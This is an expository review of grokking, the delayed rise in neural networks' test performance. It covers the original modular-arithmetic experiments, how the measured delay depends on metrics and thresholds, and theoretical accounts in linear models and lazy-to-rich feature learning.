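# Grokking: What Theory Explains on Synthetic Tasks and What Remains Unexplained on Real Data

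## What grokking is and how it was found

Grokking is a delayed improvement in a neural network's test performance. The network first fits its training examples while doing badly on held-out examples. Training continues with no apparent benefit, and then performance on the held-out examples rises, sometimes to perfect accuracy. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, after observing it in small networks trained on arithmetic. Researchers still understand it best on arithmetic tasks of this kind.

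### The 2022 experiment

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. Clock arithmetic has modulus 12, so 11 + 2 = 1. With a modulus of 97, the 97 × 97 possible sums fill a square table with one answer in each cell. Power and colleagues gave a network some of the cells and tested whether it could fill in the rest, which they compared to solving a Sudoku. They built such tables for about a dozen operations, including modular addition, subtraction and division, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects. Every number entered the network as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 follows 4 or that the symbols stood for numbers.

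For each run, the researchers drew a random fraction of the equations for training and kept the rest for testing. The network was a small transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights (the numbers that training changes), not counting those that encode the symbols. The paper's main example used division modulo 97 and trained on half of the table, or 4,656 equations, since division by zero is excluded. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a batch of examples. Test accuracy stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. At the paper's usual batch size of 512, nine steps cover the training set once, so the network went through the same equations roughly 100,000 times, and it had already fitted them before nearly all of those passes.

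Modular addition, which many later papers use, is a fair substitute for modular division. Multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo a prime p gives the same table as adding modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed, and division corresponds to subtraction in the same way. Power and colleagues point out that there is no difference for a network that receives only bare symbols, and x/y and x − y needed about the same amount of training data.

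The long training that revealed grokking was unplanned. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports Alethea Power's account that the team member in charge of the run went on vacation and forgot to stop it. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left some experiments running for days when they had meant to run them for hours. The two accounts are compatible. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* traces the name to Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, in which to grok something is to understand it so deeply that one merges with it. The name suggests more than was observed, which was only a rise in test accuracy.

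Grokking was discovered only by accident because engineers usually stop training once performance on held-back data starts to worsen. In the division run, the test loss, a measure of error, rose from about 100 steps until about 100,000. An engineer following the usual practice would have stopped soon after step 100, with 99.99% of the run left.

The delay also depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. Power and colleagues found that long delays were typical only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise within their step budget. With more data, the training and test curves ran close together. For permutations, with about 25–30% of the table in training, each 1% cut in training data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40–50%. The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. On the polynomial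 x³ + xy² + y, modulo 97, the network never generalised within the budget, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

### The terms of training

Addition modulo 97 can illustrate the terms used to explain grokking. Given a sum such as 40 + 60, the network assigns a probability to each of the 97 possible answers. The training loss measures how far those probabilities are from the truth on the training sums. Its most common form, cross-entropy, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. Spreading the probability evenly gives a loss of ln 97, about 4.6, and complete certainty in the right answer gives zero. Test accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of held-back sums for which the right answer (3 for 40 + 60) has the highest probability. Power and colleagues call this "validation accuracy". Guessing scores about 1%.

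A network interpolates its training data when it gets all or almost all of the training sums right. It overfits when it does well on the training sums but not as well on the held-back ones. In the extreme case, the network has in effect stored a list of answers.

The weight norm is the overall size of the network's weights, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, so a weight stays large only while fitting the training sums keeps increasing its size. The initialisation scale is the size of the random weights with which training starts.

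That starting size affects what kind of learning follows. A network turns each symbol into a list of internal numbers, its features, and computes an answer from them. In the lazy regime training barely changes the features, and the network behaves like a linear model that mixes fixed random features in whatever proportions reproduce the training sums. If w₀ stands for the initial weights and w for the current ones, the output f on an input x obeys

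f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f(w₀, x) lists how sensitive the output is to each weight at the start. In the rich regime the features themselves change. On modular addition the lists for the numbers 0 to 96 go from a random scatter to a circle, on which the network can add by trigonometry. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, note that large initial weights push a network towards the lazy regime, and that multiplying its output by a large constant does so too.

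### Three phases and a delay

*A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) divides a typical run into memorisation, plateau and generalisation. In its example, the network fits its training data within 1,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set), test accuracy stays low until about epoch 4,000, and it reaches its final level between epochs 4,000 and 8,000. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves much the same sequence for ridge regression, a linear model with weight decay, where the model overfits early, still generalises poorly long afterwards, and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small test error.

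In the division run, test loss rose for most of the plateau in accuracy, so the weights were still changing. The late rise in accuracy was also less abrupt than its reputation suggests. By the published step counts, it began at about 100,000 steps and finished near a million, so it lasted far longer than the plateau before it. It looks like a jump when time is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

The grokking delay is the number of training steps between fitting the training data and reaching a stated level of test performance. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) writes the level, τ, into the definition:

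Δt(τ) = t_test(τ) − t_train(τ),

where each t is the first checkpoint at which the accuracy in question reaches τ. Keeping τ in view is wise, because the field has no agreed value for it. That paper takes 80% as its main threshold. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) takes 99% for training and test alike. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, ask for 99% in training but only 98% in testing, because some of their runs sat above 98% for many epochs before test accuracy matched training accuracy, and they did not want to count those as grokking. Such a run has a long delay at one threshold and perhaps none at a threshold one point lower.

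Other conventions also affect the measured delay. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) evaluates test accuracy only every 200 epochs, so its crossing times are no more precise than that. It also separates the first time accuracy crosses 95% from the first time it crosses and stays above, since accuracy can fall again. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* excludes runs that never generalize from its mean delay, though it reports how many there were. Averaging only the successful runs tends to understate the delay, especially in settings where many runs fail.

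Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fit an S-shaped curve to each accuracy record and take its midpoint as the time of the rise, because a single crossing is noisy. They then divide the delay by the time training accuracy took to rise. This relative gap can be compared across tasks of different difficulty. In both of their settings, a linear model and a small network that computes the parity of a bit string, test accuracy tended to rise more gradually when the relative gap was larger.

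### How the measure shapes the curve

Loss can fall smoothly while accuracy stays flat and then jumps, because accuracy depends only on whether the right answer has the highest probability. If the probability of the right answer to one sum rises from 0.01 to 0.45 while a wrong answer stays at 0.5, accuracy on that sum remains zero, but its cross-entropy drops from 4.6 to 0.8.

Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, work the effect out exactly. They train one linear model to copy another and count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. With random Gaussian inputs, accuracy is then a fixed function of the loss L:

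accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L)),

where erf is the error function, a standard S-shaped curve. Suppose the loss falls tenfold in every thousand steps, starting from 1,000ε. Accuracy then reads 2.5%, 8%, 25%, 68% and 99.8% at successive thousands. Three-quarters of the gain comes in the last two intervals, although the loss has been shrinking at a constant rate throughout. Nothing changes in the model as the loss passes ε. Levi and colleagues conclude that a sharp rise in accuracy need not mark any passage from memorising to understanding, and for their model that is plainly right.

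Kumar and colleagues make the same complaint about another regression task, where the targets are numbers instead of a list of possible answers. When they replotted one run with several error tolerances, grokking appeared at some tolerances but not at others. Test loss tracked training loss throughout the run, so they recommend studying loss.

The choice of metric cannot account for the original observation of grokking, because on modular arithmetic the delay also appears in the loss. In a modular-addition run by Kumar and colleagues, training accuracy became perfect at about 2,000 epochs, when the training loss was near 0.06. The test loss did not fall below 0.06 until 3,000 to 4,000 epochs, which is when test accuracy rose. The 2022 division run, in which test loss climbed for a long time, is an even clearer case. Sudden rises can also remain visible under a different metric. In language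 models that learn by filling in masked words, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) replaced accuracy on grammatical tests with a continuous score, the relative probability of the correct sentence, and still found a sudden change. The choice of metric can nevertheless exaggerate how sudden a rise is, and on regression tasks with an arbitrary tolerance it can create the entire delay.

In double descent, a related phenomenon, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows or trains for longer. The peak comes near the point where the model can only just fit its training data. Power and colleagues thought grokking might be distinct because, in their experiments, the second fall in test loss came far beyond that point and test accuracy did not dip. Later researchers have tried to unify the two.

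### What needs explaining

Bertolotti and Cazzola ask what drives generalisation if the training loss is already near zero. Their question combines three issues, and a theory can resolve one without addressing the others.

A network can keep changing after its training loss is near zero, partly because the loss is not exactly zero. Cross-entropy reaches zero only at complete certainty, so a network with perfect training accuracy still has a small gradient. Weight decay also keeps shrinking the weights whatever the loss, and training on random batches adds noise. Power and colleagues found weight decay the most effective of the interventions they tried on the permutation task, where it more than halved the data needed compared with most of the others. But they did not use it in the headline division run, so it cannot explain why the weights kept changing there.

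To explain why test performance improves, a theory of grokking has to connect whatever moves the weights to the rule behind the data. Training on half of the division table leaves 4,656 cells blank, each with 97 possible entries, so 97⁴⁶⁵⁶ completed tables agree with every training equation. Only one of them is the correct division table, and fitting the training half does not favour it over the rest. The network could also fit data that broke the rule. When Power and colleagues scrambled the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations, training accuracy still reached 100%. An explanation based on weight decay must therefore show both that weight decay leads to small weights and that networks with small weights divide correctly where networks with large weights do not.

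*Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) separated three questions: why networks generalise on these tasks at all, why they do so late, and why the required training time grows without limit as the training set shrinks towards a critical size. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, add that fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are distinct events. In their model, the useful feature can be almost fully learned while leftover weights on irrelevant inputs keep test accuracy below the target, in some settings permanently. Song and Ye found that some small transformers generalised with no delay, even though they had the capacity to memorise their training equations. Consistent delays appeared at roughly the model size where memorising an equivalent set of random answers became as fast as learning modular division.

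## Proofs in linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. It has no hidden layers, and training cannot change its features. It can still grok, because the training data may leave some of its weights undetermined. With 100 training examples and 1,000 weights, infinitely many settings of the weights fit every example, but they give different predictions on new inputs. The setting that training reaches first depends on the random starting weights. Weight decay slowly removes the influence of those starting weights, so it can change the setting that training ends at.

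### A worked example

Xu and colleagues begin their proof for ridge regression with the simplest target, a function that is zero everywhere. As an illustration, suppose a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ starts with both weights at 1 and trains on the single input (1, 0). Its output on that input is w₁, so the training loss, half the squared error, is w₁²/2. The gradient of this loss pushes w₁ towards zero but leaves w₂ at 1. On the test input (0, 1), the output is w₂, so the error is still 1.

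With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the two weights by fixed factors:

w₁ → (1 − ηh − ηλ) w₁

w₂ → (1 − ηλ) w₂

Here h is the data eigenvalue, a measure of how strongly the training inputs vary in a given direction, and in this example it is 1. Take η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. Then w₁ shrinks by about 10% a step and w₂ by 0.001%. A hundredfold fall in squared error needs a tenfold fall in the weight, which takes

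ln 10 / −ln 0.89999 ≈ 22 steps for w₁, and

ln 10 / −ln 0.99999 ≈ 230,000 steps for w₂.

The test loss on (0, 1) therefore lags the training loss by a factor of about 10,000. With a tenth of the weight decay, the fit still takes 22 steps, but the wait rises to 2.3 million steps. During the wait, weight decay only shrinks w₂, which the training data does not affect. With no weight decay, w₂ stays at 1 and the model never generalises.

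The same split holds with m weights and n examples. The examples constrain at most n directions in the space of weights, and only weight decay acts on the remaining m − n or more. If the starting weights are random with variance ν², Xu and colleagues prove that the test loss at step t is at least

μ (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ (m − n) ν² / 2

with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−(m−n)/32), where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance over all possible inputs. With 900 more weights than examples, the chance of an exception is at most about one in a trillion.

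The test loss on (0, 1) falls exponentially from the first step, so it has no plateau. Xu and colleagues saw the usual flat stretch and late rise only when they plotted the share of inputs whose squared error was below a tolerance.

An unconstrained direction matters only if new inputs expose it. If inputs like (0, 1) never occurred, w₂ could keep any value without harm. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, makes this distinction exact for linear models, and proves that among the directions the training data miss, only those that affect predictions on new data contribute to the slow late fall in test error. Kim also solves the case with momentum, where each step carries over a fraction β of the previous one. For weak weight decay, the number of steps needed is about

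((1 − β) / ηλ) · ln(starting size / target size),

where the sizes are those of the weights in the directions that matter. With β = 0.9, the 230,000 steps of the example become 23,000. This speed-up applies when weight decay enters through the gradient and so builds up in the momentum. If the training rule shrinks the weights separately, the factor 1 − β disappears and the wait returns to 230,000. Two experiments with the same nominal weight decay can thus differ tenfold in their delay.

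Kim then measured the delay in a network trained on modular addition. On logarithmic axes, the delay rose with (1 − β)/ηλ at a slope of 1.01; the predicted slope was 1. This is good evidence that weight decay controls the timescale of the delay in that network, but weaker evidence for the rest of the linear account, since any theory in which weight decay drives the late phase predicts much the same slope. Kim's theory also assumes the features stay fixed, but Kim reports that changes in the features matter quantitatively in this test.

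### The general theorem

A target of zero makes generalisation easy, because shrinking every weight is bound to reach it. The main theorem of Xu and colleagues covers any target that is linear in the model's own features, with true weights w*. It assumes that the labels contain no noise, that no feature vector is longer than b, and that the starting weights w₀ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance ν². It also needs the following, up to constant factors:

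- The number of examples n is at least b⁴‖w*‖⁴ ln(1/δ) / ε², where ε is the target loss and δ the permitted chance of failure.
- The number of weights m exceeds n by at least the largest of ln(1/δ), ‖w*‖²/ν² and c/(μν²), where c is the test loss that counts as poor.
- The weight decay λ is at most the smaller of ε/‖w*‖² and b√ε/‖w*‖.

The learning rate must also be below 1/(λ + b²). Let t₁ be the last step at which the training loss is still ε or more, and t₂ the first at which the test loss is down to c, with c no smaller than ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

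t₁ ≤ ln(6b²‖w₀‖² / ε) / (2ηh)

t₂ ≥ ln[ (m − n)ν² / (2(√(c/μ) + ‖w*‖)²) ] / (4ηλ),

where h is now the smallest nonzero data eigenvalue. After enough steps the test loss also falls below ε and stays there.

The difference t₂ − t₁ is the grokking delay, measured by loss instead of accuracy. Weight decay appears only in the bound on t₂, so a small enough λ makes the guaranteed delay arbitrarily long. Larger starting weights also lengthen it, but only logarithmically. Xu and colleagues give sharper bounds for Gaussian features. With their default settings (100 examples, 1,000 weights, η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and both loss thresholds at 0.01), these bounds imply that the model fits typical data within about 1,500 steps and generalises no earlier than about step 12,000.

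The proof also shows why weight decay, which keeps the weights small, helps the model generalise. The regularised solution has norm at most ‖w*‖. For linear functions with weights of norm at most B, the capacity to match random labels on n examples is at most B√(L/n), where L is the average squared length of the feature vectors. The number of weights does not appear in this bound, so with enough examples, a small-norm fit that does well in training must also do well on new inputs, even if the model has far more weights than examples.

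The accompanying ridge experiments test less than the theorem covers. Their target has norm 1, and each of the 1,000 features has variance 1/1,000, so a model that outputs zero for every input has a test loss of 0.001, a tenth of the loss that counted as generalising. The runs confirm the predicted effect of weight decay and starting scale on the delay, but the delay they measure is mainly the time it takes for the influence of the starting weights to fade, and not much of it is spent learning the target. With enough examples, the theorem also covers targets that the zero function misses by far more than ε.

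Starting all the weights at zero would also avoid the delay in this model. Gradient descent without weight decay would then go straight to the smallest weights that fit the data, which is where the delayed run ends up when the weight decay is very small. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the delay as a move from a badly chosen prior to a well chosen one.

The proof does not cover noisy labels. Xu and colleagues observed grokking with noisy labels, and the noise level barely changed its timing. But their method fails when the model cannot represent the target exactly, since an arbitrarily small weight decay may then prevent generalisation entirely. This is a serious gap in a theory meant to apply to natural data.

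### A weak feature among many noise features

Gning and Dohmatob obtain a delay from a different source. In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One input, the core feature, equals sy, where s is a small positive number, the signal strength. The other d inputs, z, are Gaussian noise of unit size and have nothing to do with the label. A model could classify perfectly from the core feature alone, however small s is. The output is

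f = uv · (sy) + z · w,

with trainable numbers u and v and noise weights w. Because u and v multiply each other, the model is linear in its inputs but not in its parameters.

Write θ = suv for the contribution of the core feature. A value of 1 means that it alone reproduces the labels. If u and v start equal, training in small steps on the squared loss obeys

dw/dt = (1 − θ)a − Cw

dθ/dt = 2s(1 − θ − a·w)θ − 2λθ.

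The vector a contains the chance correlations between the noise features and the labels in the training set, and C is the covariance matrix of the noise features in that set, with λ added to its diagonal. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

No factor of s slows the noise weights, so they soon settle at the values that best fit whatever the core feature leaves unexplained. The growth of θ carries a factor of s, and also a factor of θ itself, so a small core contribution grows slowly at first. With d noise features and n examples, the noise can account by chance for about a share d/n of the variation in the labels. The core feature learns from the remainder. Without weight decay its equation becomes, approximately,

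dθ/dt = 2s(1 − d/n)(1 − θ)θ,

which describes an S-shaped curve with time scale

ℓ = 1 / (2s(1 − d/n)).

Halving the signal strength doubles the wait.

Test accuracy depends only on θ/‖w‖, the core contribution relative to the size of the noise weights. With 400 examples, 360 noise features, s = 0.01 and θ starting at 0.1, the noise weights soon bring training accuracy to about 99.96%, while test accuracy is still near 51%. The time scale ℓ is 500, and test accuracy reaches 95% at a time of about 1,900, when θ is about 0.83. With a learning rate of 0.5, that is 3,800 steps. Gning and Dohmatob varied the starting value of θ in simulations with the same numbers of examples and features. The delay grew linearly with the initial value of ln(1/θ), as the theory predicts.

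Grokking occurs in this model without weight decay. Weight decay ended the delay in the ridge example, but here it lengthens the delay and, beyond a threshold, makes the target accuracy unreachable. The final value of θ is 1 − λ/(s(1 − d/n)), or zero if that is negative. In the example just given, any λ above about 0.00017 keeps test accuracy permanently below 95%. The two proofs therefore rule out any general claim that weight decay causes grokking or eliminates it. Whether the networks in the original experiments need weight decay has to be tested empirically.

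The early fit in this model is also less complete than in ridge regression. In the example, about 8% of the training loss remains when the noise weights settle, and that remaining error drives θ upwards. With half as many noise features as examples, and a negligible core contribution at the start, noise can bring training accuracy to only about 84%. Few people would call the later improvement grokking. With more noise features than examples, the noise fits every label, so no error remains from which to learn the core feature, and test accuracy ends at chance. The delay in Xu and colleagues' result requires more weights than examples, whereas the delay in Gning and Dohmatob's requires fewer noise features than examples, but not many fewer.

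### Near the interpolation threshold

When d approaches n from below, the factor 1 − d/n makes ℓ grow without limit. A further delay comes on top of this. The noise weights settle at a size of about (1 − θ)√(d/(n − d)), and the square root becomes large. At d/n = 0.9, a core contribution of θ = 0.9 leaves noise weights of size 0.3 and gives a test accuracy of about 99.9%. At d/n = 0.9875, the same θ leaves noise weights of size 0.89, and test accuracy is only about 84%. The core feature is equally well learned in both cases. Gning and Dohmatob show that, near the threshold, the time between learning the core feature to any fixed level and reaching the accuracy target is about

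(ℓ/2) · ln(1 / (1 − d/n)),

provided that the signal is very weak. The gap between the two events thus grows faster than the time scale of learning itself.

Earlier work had already found long delays near such thresholds. Levi and colleagues trained a linear model with d Gaussian inputs on n examples, without weight decay, and derived a delay of about

ln(1 / (1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²), with r = d/n.

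By this formula, the delay is about 80 times as long at r = 0.9 as at r = 0.5, and it diverges as r approaches 1. When r exceeds 1, some directions get no training signal, and the test loss never reaches zero. The derivation treats the initial error as equally large in every direction and keeps only the late-time behaviour, so it is not a proof.

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, found a similar threshold at d/n = 1/2 in logistic classification, where the model outputs a probability for one of two classes. In their simplified version, every example has the same label, so the right solution is to grow the constant term in the output until it outweighs all the other terms. Training reaches this solution unless some plane through the origin has all the training points on one side. In that case, the model can also lower its loss by growing the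 weights on the noisy inputs, and it overfits permanently. In large samples, such a plane almost surely exists when d/n is above 1/2 and almost surely does not when it is below. Just below 1/2, the weights on the noisy inputs eventually stop growing, but only at a very large size, and the model can overfit for an arbitrarily long time first. These results hold in the limit of infinitely many examples and inputs, and Xu and colleagues do not count them as a rigorous proof of grokking.

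Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking generally happens close to a threshold of this kind. The ridge theorem shows that this closeness is not required in general, because it allows any number of weights beyond the minimum, including thousands of times the number of examples. A classifier can also be slow to generalize when it is well away from the threshold. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) studies two classes separated by a fixed gap, with training by plain gradient descent without weight decay. If one class has more of the training points nearest the boundary, those points push the boundary off centre. The constant term then settles at a fixed value, while the other weights grow only like the logarithm of the number of steps. The boundary's offset is the constant term divided by the size of the other weights,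 so halving the offset requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

### How much there is to gain

A slow direction explains when test error falls, but not by how much. In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) leave out time and compare two solutions to the same regression problem, one that fits the training data almost exactly and one that fits them exactly. If the exact fit has much lower test error, then test error can still fall a lot late in training, as the fit goes from almost exact to exact.

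They choose the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖₂ + κ‖w‖ᵣ,

where X holds the inputs, y the labels, and κ (up to a scaling factor) the strength of the regularisation. The error is deliberately not squared, which lets the solution fit the data exactly once κ is below a critical value. The exponent r sets the norm. At r = 2 it is the usual one, which spreads weight over many features. At r = 1 it is the sum of the absolute values, which favours solutions with few nonzero weights. Kur and colleagues measure the late gain as the fall in test error per unit fall in training error, just before the fit becomes exact.

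For a target with few nonzero weights and a model with many more weights than examples, they prove that this gain is positive for r between 1 and 2. The gain increases as r falls towards 1 and as the target becomes sparser. With r = 1, no noise and exactly the critical number of examples for recovering the target, the gain is infinite, meaning that test error falls faster than training error by an unbounded factor. In an even more extreme construction, a slight change to a norm built to resemble the r = 1 norm takes the solution from recovering the target exactly to a test error as bad as that of predicting zero everywhere, with negligible training error in both cases.

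The gain can be zero or negative. With noisy labels, the last stretch of fitting increases test error for r = 1 and r = 2. If the target has no sparse structure (Gaussian weights throughout), exact fitting also increases test error for every r from 1 up to 2. For r = 2 without noise, the gain is zero.

That last result seems to contradict the ridge theorem, which uses the r = 2 norm and still produces a dramatic late improvement. Kur and colleagues attribute the difference to the starting weights. In ridge regression trained by gradient descent, the late improvement comes from the decay of random initial weights, which a solution defined purely by minimisation doesn't have. The two theories therefore explain different improvements, one from the decay of the initial weights and the other from a penalty that suits the structure of the target. A real training run could contain either or both.

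Penalties that favour sparsity can arise without being chosen explicitly. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, ordinary weight decay on u and v amounts to a penalty of (λ/s)|θ| on the core contribution. This is an r = 1 penalty, and it is heavy when the signal is weak. Kur and colleagues trained diagonal linear networks, which also build each coefficient from products of two weights, with 2,000 examples and 10,000 coefficients. In such networks, a small initialisation acts like the r = 1 norm and a large one like r = 2. The late gain was larger with smaller initialisation and with sparser targets, consistent with the theorems.

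They also trained transformers on modular arithmetic and found smaller late gains when they scaled up the network's output. This agrees with the theory but tests it only loosely, because scaling the output also pushes a network towards the lazy regime, which would reduce feature learning regardless of the effective norm, and because nobody has yet identified the features in which the modular task is sparse.

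### Features supplied in advance

Together these results show that grokking requires neither depth nor the discovery of new features. A long delay followed by good generalisation is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network has found a rule.

Proofs in linear models do not explain how a network finds a solution that generalizes. Suppose a linear model of addition modulo 97 has a separate feature for each of the 9,409 cells of the addition table and is trained on half of them with weight decay. It fits the training cells quickly. The weights for the blank cells are unconstrained, so weight decay slowly shrinks them to zero, just as it shrank w₂. The model then gives all 97 possible answers the same score in every blank cell, so despite the fast fit and slow decay, its test accuracy is no better than chance. The ridge theorem does not apply here, because its condition on sample size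 requires more equations than the table contains.

The task becomes easy for a linear model if its input features are the cosines and sines of 2πk(a + b)/97 for whole numbers k, instead of the cells. The correct answer c maximises the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97) over k, and that sum is linear in the new features. But these features already contain most of the solution, whereas the network in the 2022 experiments received only symbols and had to learn equivalent features.

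Gning and Dohmatob acknowledge that their model omits feature learning. They motivate it with sparse parity, a task in which the label is the product of a few unknown bits of the input, so a network must first find which bits matter. Their model starts after that search and follows only the competition between the useful feature and the noise. Kim likewise lists the creation of new features among the things the weight-decay mechanism does not explain.

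Extending the proofs to networks that learn their own features has proved hard even for trivial targets. Xu and colleagues tried a two-layer network with a target of zero, training only its hidden layer. Standard theory for the lazy regime guarantees that each neuron stays close to its starting weights, but the network could still begin to generalise well, because many tiny changes across the neurons can add up to the correct output. They therefore could not prove that the overfitting lasts, so they could not bound the delay before generalisation.

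## Proofs about nonlinear networks that fit first and simplify later

Kumar and colleagues propose that grokking occurs when a network learns new features late. The network first fits the training data in the lazy regime, and if its initial features suit the task badly, test performance stays poor until those features change.

### Delaying feature learning

Kumar and colleagues tested the idea on a regression task simple enough to analyse. Their network has N hidden neurons with weight vectors wᵢ, and it computes

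f(x) = (A/N) · Σ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

The target is ½(β · x)², so it depends on only one direction, β, of the D-dimensional input. A scales the network's output. A large A makes training lazy, because a tiny change in the weights can then fit the training data. Dividing the learning rate by A² keeps the early fit equally fast for every A.

The weight vectors initially point in all directions equally. Learning the target with these initial features takes about D²/(2ε) examples, while a network that aligns its features with β needs only a number proportional to D. For D = 100 and ε = 0.1, the first number is 50,000 and the second is some multiple of 100. Kumar and colleagues expected grokking between these two sample sizes, where there is enough data only for a network that learns features, and they found it there.

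The test error of this network splits exactly into three terms:

¼(|β|²/D − Aε Tr M/D)² + ‖AεM − ββᵀ‖²/(2D²) + A²|w̄|²/D.

Here w̄ is the average weight vector, M is the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ, and Tr M is the sum of M's diagonal entries. The first term measures whether the weights have the right overall size, and the second measures whether they align with β. The third is the network's linear response, which should be zero because the target is purely quadratic. In a run that grokked, this linear term caused an early rise in test loss because the initial features favour linear functions. Test loss fell after 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, as the weights aligned with β.

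With the initial weights unchanged, raising A lengthened the delay and lowering A removed it. The same adjustment worked on a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. Large initial weights also make training lazy, which would explain why they lengthen the delay too. *Position* (2025) studies simplified networks whose layers are all linear and reduces these controls to one ratio, the size of the initial weights relative to the target. The delay shrinks when this ratio is small.

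The polynomial runs used no weight decay, and the weight norm rose while the network grokked, as it did in a two-layer network that grokked addition modulo 23. A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking, although *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the norm's causal role as unclear. Kumar and colleagues' mechanism passes several experimental tests, but they do not prove grokking or derive a formula for the length of the delay or the number of examples required.

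Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, tested the account by speeding up the lazy phase. In that phase the training error splits into independent components, and each shrinks at a rate equal to its eigenvalue k, so components with small eigenvalues shrink slowly. A preconditioner, which rescales the gradient using the curvature of the loss, changes the rate to k/(μ + k) for a chosen constant μ, so all components with k well above μ shrink at nearly the same speed. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with initial weights eight times the usual size, the preconditioner shortened the delay but lowered the final test accuracy. Switching to an ordinary optimiser after the lazy phase restored the accuracy. These results support the lazy-to-rich account, but somewhat less strongly than Jiang and colleagues claim, because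 the preconditioner also changes training after the lazy phase, where their analysis no longer applies.

### Large initial weights and a sharp change

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove part of this account in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. Training starts from weights αθ₀, where θ₀ is fixed and α is large, and uses a small weight decay λ. The theorems describe the limit in which α grows and λ shrinks as a power of α. They assume infinitely small training steps, an initial output of zero, and a network that is smooth and homogeneous. Homogeneity means that multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by cᴸ, which holds with L = 2 for a standard two-layer network without output biases.

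The argument runs as follows.

1. Weight decay shrinks the weights, but their direction hardly changes. To a good approximation θ(t) = αe^(−λt)θ₀.
2. Let δ be the small departure from that path, divided by αe^(−λt). By homogeneity, the output on an input x is about (αe^(−λt))ᴸ · ∇f(θ₀, x) · δ, which is a linear model with fixed features.
3. While the factor (αe^(−λt))ᴸ is large, a minute δ is enough to fit the training data. The network therefore stays lazy even though its weight norm may have fallen a great deal.
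4. The factor comes down to about 1 at time (ln α)/λ. Fitting the data now requires a real change of direction, and the features begin to change.

For any fixed c between 0 and 1, the network still behaves as a lazy model at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ. At some moment between (ln α)/λ and (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, its weights come close to a KKT point of a different problem. In regression, that problem is to find the smallest weights that fit every training example. Because c can be arbitrarily small, the change is sharp relative to the training time before it.

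A KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, is a point where, to first order, no small change to the weights that preserves the fit reduces their norm. The smallest fitting weights normally satisfy this condition, but other points can too. Suppose two weights fit the data whenever w₂ = w₁² − 1. At (0, −1) the curve is perpendicular to the line from the origin, so (0, −1) is a KKT point. But the curve also passes through (0.71, −0.5), which is closer to the origin, at distance 0.87 rather than 1. A network could therefore end up at (0, −1) without contradicting the theorem.

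In classification, the corresponding problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example an output with the correct sign and a size of at least 1. This is equivalent to fixing the size of the weights and maximising the margin, which is the smallest output on any training example.

The general theorems do not require the lazy solution to generalise poorly or the later one to generalise well. Lyu and colleagues demonstrate both possibilities with a diagonal linear network, which gives the kth input an overall weight of uₖ² − vₖ². Its early solution has the largest margin for a given r = 2 norm, while the late problem favours the largest margin for a given r = 1 norm, which suits sparse targets. When the labels depended on 3 of 100,000 inputs, a network trained on 256 examples grokked. When the labels came from a rule suited to the r = 2 norm, the network reached 100% test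 accuracy early and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". The dynamics are the same in both cases, so whether the late change helps depends only on the data.

The proof is fuller for matrix completion, the task of filling in a partly observed table. Lyu and colleagues show that the lazy solution reproduces every observed entry and puts zero in every blank one, apart from those it can copy by symmetry. A separate theorem shows that training eventually recovers the whole table to within a small error if enough entries are observed and the table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate all its rows. This theorem does not establish when the recovery happens, so it does not prove that the recovery coincides with the sharp change.

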